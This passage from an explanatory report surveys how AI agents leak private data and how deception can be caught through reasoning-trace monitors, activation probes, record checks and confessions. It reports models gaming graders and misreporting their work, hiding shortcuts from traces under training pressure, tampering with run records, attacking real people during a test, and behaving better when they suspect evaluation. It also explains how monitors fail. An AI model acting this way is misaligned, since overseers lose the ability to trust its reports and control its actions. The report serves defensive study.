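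Agents can violate privacy without breaking into systems. *CI-Work*, a test of agents doing ordinary office tasks, found privacy violations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on the model. Agents that did more of the task often violated privacy more.

An automatic check can run before each action. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker lists every flow of information in a planned message, with its sender, recipient, subject, content and terms, and decides whether to allow or withhold each one. On recorded tasks, it reduced leaks from 33.1% to 8.3% with GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% with DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft also tested OpenAI's o3 in live settings where it used tools such as Gmail, and compared PrivacyChecker with a general instruction to respect privacy:

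| Setting | Leaks with a general instruction | Leaks with PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools, recorded tasks | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Two tools, live | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Three tools, recorded tasks | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Three tools, live | 28.6% | 16.7% |

The check helped in every setting, but a leak in one of every six live tasks with three tools is still far too high a rate if each leak is permanent. In the o3 tests, PrivacyChecker was part of the model's instructions. Developers can also run it as a separate gate that every action has to pass. Microsoft reports that this version reduces leaks too, but gives no separate figures for it.

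The other option is to ask the user. In AirGapAgent's design, if a doctor's office asks for something the minimiser withheld, the user can approve or refuse the request. This would recover some of the useful answers lost by withholding information, but Bagdasarian and colleagues' main results don't include this step, so they don't show how often users would be interrupted or how well users would decide.

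A rough estimate suggests the interruptions would be frequent. In CIMemories, a task requires about seven personal details on average. AirGapAgent withheld about 11% of needed details in the ordinary test. If each withheld detail led to a request, and the failures were independent, the user would get at least one request in 57% of tasks (1 − 0.887⁷). The two studies use different data, so the true figure could be quite different. People asked to approve something in half their tasks may start approving without reading, and an attacker could exploit that by asking often.

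Approval requests should work best if they're rare and specific. If the assistant only asks "Send email to HR?", Maria has no chance to notice her diagnosis in the third paragraph. The assistant should show her the recipient and the private details in the draft, and ask only when the automatic check is inconclusive or a mistake would be serious.

Ordinary access controls can remove some of these decisions. If the database in the online shop described at the start returned only the customer's own orders, the neighbour's phone number would never reach the assistant. A fixed rule doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so a story about aliens can't change it. Bagdasarian and colleagues object that fixed rules can't cover every situation an assistant might face. That is true of a personal assistant with access to someone's whole inbox, but a shop's support assistant has a much narrower job.

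### The best time depends on the source of the information

Developers can best stop leaks of memorised information during training, because copy filters miss near copies and may not index rare facts. Differential privacy seems most worthwhile when the training data is confidential, such as patients' records. For text from the public web, it probably reduces quality too much for most developers, who will have to rely on deduplication, removing personal details from the data, and a filter that detects near copies.

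For information in the context, the evidence favours limiting what the model receives and then checking each message before it goes out. Limiting what the model receives matters most when the recipient might be hostile or the private fact is easy to infer. Checking each message catches details that the task needs but the particular message doesn't, such as the case number of Maria's divorce. Both steps have to happen before the agent acts. A later review can still help people cancel a leaked card or change a leaked password, but they can't change a leaked diagnosis.

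## Can deception be caught before the answer, or only after it?

Unlike a leaked diagnosis, a lie may not be visible in the message that contains it, because a convincing lie reads just like a true answer.

Deception differs from honest error because the speaker doesn't share the false belief. In the restaurant example from the start, a customer asks for a table and the assistant replies, "Your table is booked for eight," although no booking exists. If the restaurant's system sent a confirmation by mistake, the assistant made an honest error. If the system replied that it had no tables, the assistant deceived the customer. The assistant could also deceive with a true sentence, such as "I've contacted the restaurant about eight o'clock," if it left out that the restaurant had no tables.

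People disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so researchers use substitutes that can conflict with each other: what the model's context contains, what it writes in its reasoning trace, what its activations represent, and what it answers when asked directly.

A prompt check is little help, because most requests that lead to lies are as ordinary as the one in the booking example. An exchange check doesn't help in that example either, because the prompt and the answer are identical in the honest and deceptive cases, so P(deception given x, y) is the same for both. To tell them apart, a checker needs a third piece of evidence, z, which might be the trace, the activations, a record of what the model did, or a later admission.

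### Reading the reasoning trace

A model's reasoning trace may reveal what its answer hides because developers usually train the two differently. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reinforcement learning typically rewards a reasoning model for its final answer and doesn't directly grade the steps before it, so training does less to make the trace look good. Models that cheat on a task have written "Let's hack" in their traces.

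In the best-known test, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*) trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could fool the grader, for instance by making the program exit before the tests ran. GPT-4o, acting as the monitor, caught 60% of the main types of cheating when it saw only the model's actions and 95% when it also read the reasoning trace. This is cheating rather than lying in the ordinary sense, but handing in a fake fix implies that it works.

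OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) extended the comparison to 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The researchers scored each monitor by multiplying its true-positive rate by its true-negative rate, so a monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 90% of good ones scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero. Reading traces again worked better than reading actions alone, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. The researchers also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power.

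A monitor that reads a model's trace can still fail. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer (coverage). Several frontier models scored highly on both, but the method measures only normal behaviour, not attempts to evade a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adds that a monitor can misjudge a trace even when the relevant information is stated plainly.

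An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows how that could happen. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that took the reasoning trace at face value might classify the attack as harmless.

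A trace monitor can act before the commitment point because the trace is complete before the answer begins, and an agent often writes some reasoning before each action. But the operator has to make the model wait for the monitor's result. Korbak and colleagues suggest blocking a flagged response, replacing it with something safer, or reviewing it more closely. They add that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if generating another response takes little compute.

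### Google's accidental experiment

Developers may want to penalise a model during training if its trace reveals bad intentions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), analyses a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

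Over the run, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%. But features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the model had not become more honest. In a comparable run after Google had removed the grader's view of the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this comparison rests on only two runs.

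Even a perfect reader of the trace can't catch a hack that isn't mentioned in the trace, so its highest possible recall fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If we assume that the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as those features, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement.

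A made-up scoring rule shows why this happens. Suppose an honest attempt earns 4 points on average, a shortcut earns 10, and the developer deducts 8 whenever the trace mentions a shortcut. A shortcut mentioned in the trace now earns 2, less than an honest attempt, but an unmentioned one still earns 10. The model therefore scores highest by taking the shortcut and keeping it out of the trace.

Baker and colleagues had already reported the same pattern in 2025. When they penalised incriminating thoughts, their model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Google's result suggests that the problem also arises when nobody intends to train on the reasoning trace.

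An operator can therefore use the trace to block an answer, but a developer who also uses it as a training signal risks making it unreliable for monitoring. It is safer to penalise cheating using evidence from the finished code and to keep the trace monitor out of the reward. Even so, Korbak and colleagues note that training answers to look good can also affect traces, because the same weights produce both. They also worry that showing traces to users would put developers under pressure to make them look safe.

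This doesn't rule out all training on traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that explicitly training models for monitorability improved it, whether or not their traces had become less informative. It is an open question whether the gains would survive further training, but rewarding a model for being informative at least avoids the incentive in the scoring example.

### Looking for lies in the activations

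A probe might detect a lie that the model never writes about. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. They tested whether the probes worked in more realistic situations, such as when a simulated trader conceals insider dealing or a model deliberately does badly on a safety test.

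The probes ranked a deceptive response above an honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still judged this too weak for a robust defence. If deceptive answers are rare, most flags will be false alarms, as in the earlier example of a guard model on live answers. That many false alarms is tolerable when choosing which answers to review more closely, but not when blocking them.

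*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers a greater variety of lies than earlier work. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in settings that vary both why the model lies and what it lies about. The three detection methods tested, which included probes, systematically missed some kinds of lie. They had the most trouble when the transcript alone didn't show whether the model had lied. Operators most need probes in these cases, because a model that reads the transcript can handle many of the others.

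The difficulty probably comes partly from the training examples. A model told to say that Paris is in Italy may represent that falsehood very differently from how a model represents an overstatement of how well it tested some code. A probe could learn to recognise the instruction, or the topic of lying, instead of the lie.

Probes of this kind score the answer's tokens, so they can act while the model is writing and before the commitment point, if the operator holds the text back. Their main attraction is that they might distinguish lies from honest errors, which a fact-check can't do.

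### Comparing the report with the record

Many lies an agent tells about its own work can be caught without guessing at the model's state of mind. For example, a fixed rule could stop an assistant from announcing a booking unless the booking program has returned a confirmation.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong writer peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to take forbidden shortcuts. An automatic grader marked some runs as cheating, but the model's descriptions of its work looked so innocent that peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong. The code showed that Fable had reported slightly different numbers from the ones its solutions used, and the differences changed what the solutions did. Without the code, a check of the prompt and final report would probably have passed these runs.

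The operator can also compare the report with the trace. UK AISI did this with three Claude models in tests of whether they would sabotage safety research. In cases where the earlier history already included reasoning about sabotage and the model actively continued it, Mythos Preview's reasoning disagreed with its presentation of the work 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A lower rate isn't necessarily better, because a model shows no discrepancy if it either admits sabotage in both places or hides it in both.

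Comparing a model's report with a record can find false statements, but it doesn't show whether the model lied or made a mistake. The customer without a table doesn't much care which it was, and the operator should correct the message either way. The developer needs to know, because a mistake might call for a better tool and a lie for different training. The method also requires a relevant record, and a log can't show whether a model really prefers the investment it recommends or is as confident as it sounds.

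The record must also be stored where the agent can't edit it. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on monitoring frontier models, OpenAI found that its agents had tried to tamper with their own run records. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases.

If the comparison runs before the operator releases the report, it comes before the report's commitment point but too late for the actions the report describes. Many record checks happen much later than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. Those incidents weren't about deception, but they show the limits of searching old records. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August.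 Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An inexpensive first stage picked out 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious.

### Asking for a confession

The last source of evidence is the model's own admission. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a second output reporting how well it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. OpenAI rewarded the answer as usual and gave the confession a separate reward based only on honesty, and admitting a fault never lowered the answer's reward.

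This reverses the incentive in Google's accidental run. In the earlier scoring example, a model that takes a shortcut keeps its 10 points whether or not it confesses, and earns extra if it does. The method relies on the truth being the easiest way to earn that extra reward. That is plausible when the misbehaviour is blatant and the grader can verify it, but less so for a subtle lie that the grader can't detect.

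When the model lied or left out its shortcomings in the main answer, it often admitted it afterwards, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. Averaged over OpenAI's tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess to depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it did so in 20% of cases, for example, that share would be 22%. Confessions also can't cover mistakes that the model has no information about, such as the restaurant's faulty confirmation.

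An operator can ask the model for a confession after it drafts an answer but before the user sees the draft. If the model admits a problem, the operator can reject the draft or warn the user. The user waits longer for the answer, and any actions the agent took have already happened.

Järviniemi and colleagues' experiment suggests that the same idea could be applied earlier. Mythos 5 often gave the right answer when asked directly whether an attack would harm real people, even though it went on to attack in the same situation. An operator could put that question to a separate copy of the model before allowing a risky action. The researchers didn't test this as a safeguard, so its reliability is unknown.

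### Models that suspect a test

Ideally, developers would find a tendency to deceive before they release a model. But a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that support monitoring are weakening. In one of its pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, 凤凰网 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

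A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's own investigation of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring the effect on behavior, as cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, which makes it hard to know how far to discount the rest of the audit.

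peralice has some direct evidence on the size of the effect. In one tempting task, a single added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and covered one task. If the result holds more widely, though, a developer whose tests look like tests could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

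凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably shorter reasoning traces when OpenAI told them a monitor was reading. This also weakens the evidence for trace monitors, since a monitor might work well in an experiment partly because the model didn't take it into account.

More realistic tests should help. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measures both how models behave and how well they can tell evaluation from deployment. But an artificial test will always leave something out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Mythos Preview had a 24-hour review before Anthropic's staff began using it more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored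 internal use. Testing before release is still worthwhile, but a clean result is weaker evidence of honesty than it used to be, and checks on live answers matter more.

### Will traces stay informative?

The argument that models will write out their reasoning is based on how current models work. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A result computed in a late layer can't return to an earlier layer unless the model writes it down as a token. Suppose a problem needs 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and a single pass can complete at most 50. The model then needs at least 20 passes, and it has to write down intermediate results to carry them from one pass to the next. Korbak and colleagues add that models learn from human writing, so by default people can understand what the models write.

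This supports monitoring for elaborate schemes, but it guarantees less than it seems. The model could write harmless-looking reasoning and do the incriminating part without writing it down. Its reasoning could also drift from readable English as training continues. Newer architectures that reason in activations instead of words would remove the constraint.

The amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it out is also growing fast. UK AISI measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without showing any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (September 2026) that safety researchers thought Astra was reasoning less in visible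 text. OpenAI has since acknowledged that monitors are significantly less able to follow Astra's reasoning, and Google acknowledges a decline for Gemini 4 Argon.

OpenAI's outlook has changed. In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale used then didn't materially reduce monitorability. Eleven months later, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, concluded that models' reasoning will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can give models more control over what they write in the trace. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but UK AISI's results are consistent with their conclusion. In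 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some of the properties they track are weakening faster than they expected.

UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Most everyday deception isn't hard to hide and takes little reasoning. Reporting a booking that doesn't exist takes one sentence and no planning, so the model can do it without writing about it first. Keeping up a false story over weeks, through follow-up questions and conflicting logs, should take much more reasoning. Trace monitors therefore seem best suited to elaborate deception and least reliable for routine false reports, which are often the easiest lies to check against a record.

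### How early can an operator act?

The methods differ in what they can still prevent:

| Evidence | When it is available | Can it stop the false answer? | Can it stop the agent's action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Before the answer, and often before each action | Yes, if the model waits for the verdict | Yes, if the agent waits |
| Activations | While the model writes | Yes, if the operator holds back the text | Possibly, if the probe also scores commands before they run |
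| Record of actions | After the actions, before the report | Yes | No |
| Confession | After the draft | Yes, if the operator asks before release | No |
| Search of old transcripts | Days or months later | No | No, but it can help prevent a repeat |

An operator can catch some deception before the model answers, but the evidence available at that stage is getting weaker. The most dependable evidence that a report is false is usually available after the agent finishes its work and before the user reads the report. That is probably the best time to check claims about what the agent did, by comparing the finished report with a record that the agent can't change. Where no such record exists, the operator has to rely on the trace, a probe or a confession. If the danger is in an action rather than the report of it, the operator has to check earlier, even though that check will miss more.

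None of these studies compares all four kinds of evidence on the same lies at the same false-alarm rate. A good test would give the model tasks it can't complete, record what it does, and see which method first detects a false claim of success. The model would also have to treat the tasks as real.

A check after release can still help, because a correction can undo a false belief before anyone acts on it. If the customer learns at six that there is no table, they still have time to find another restaurant.
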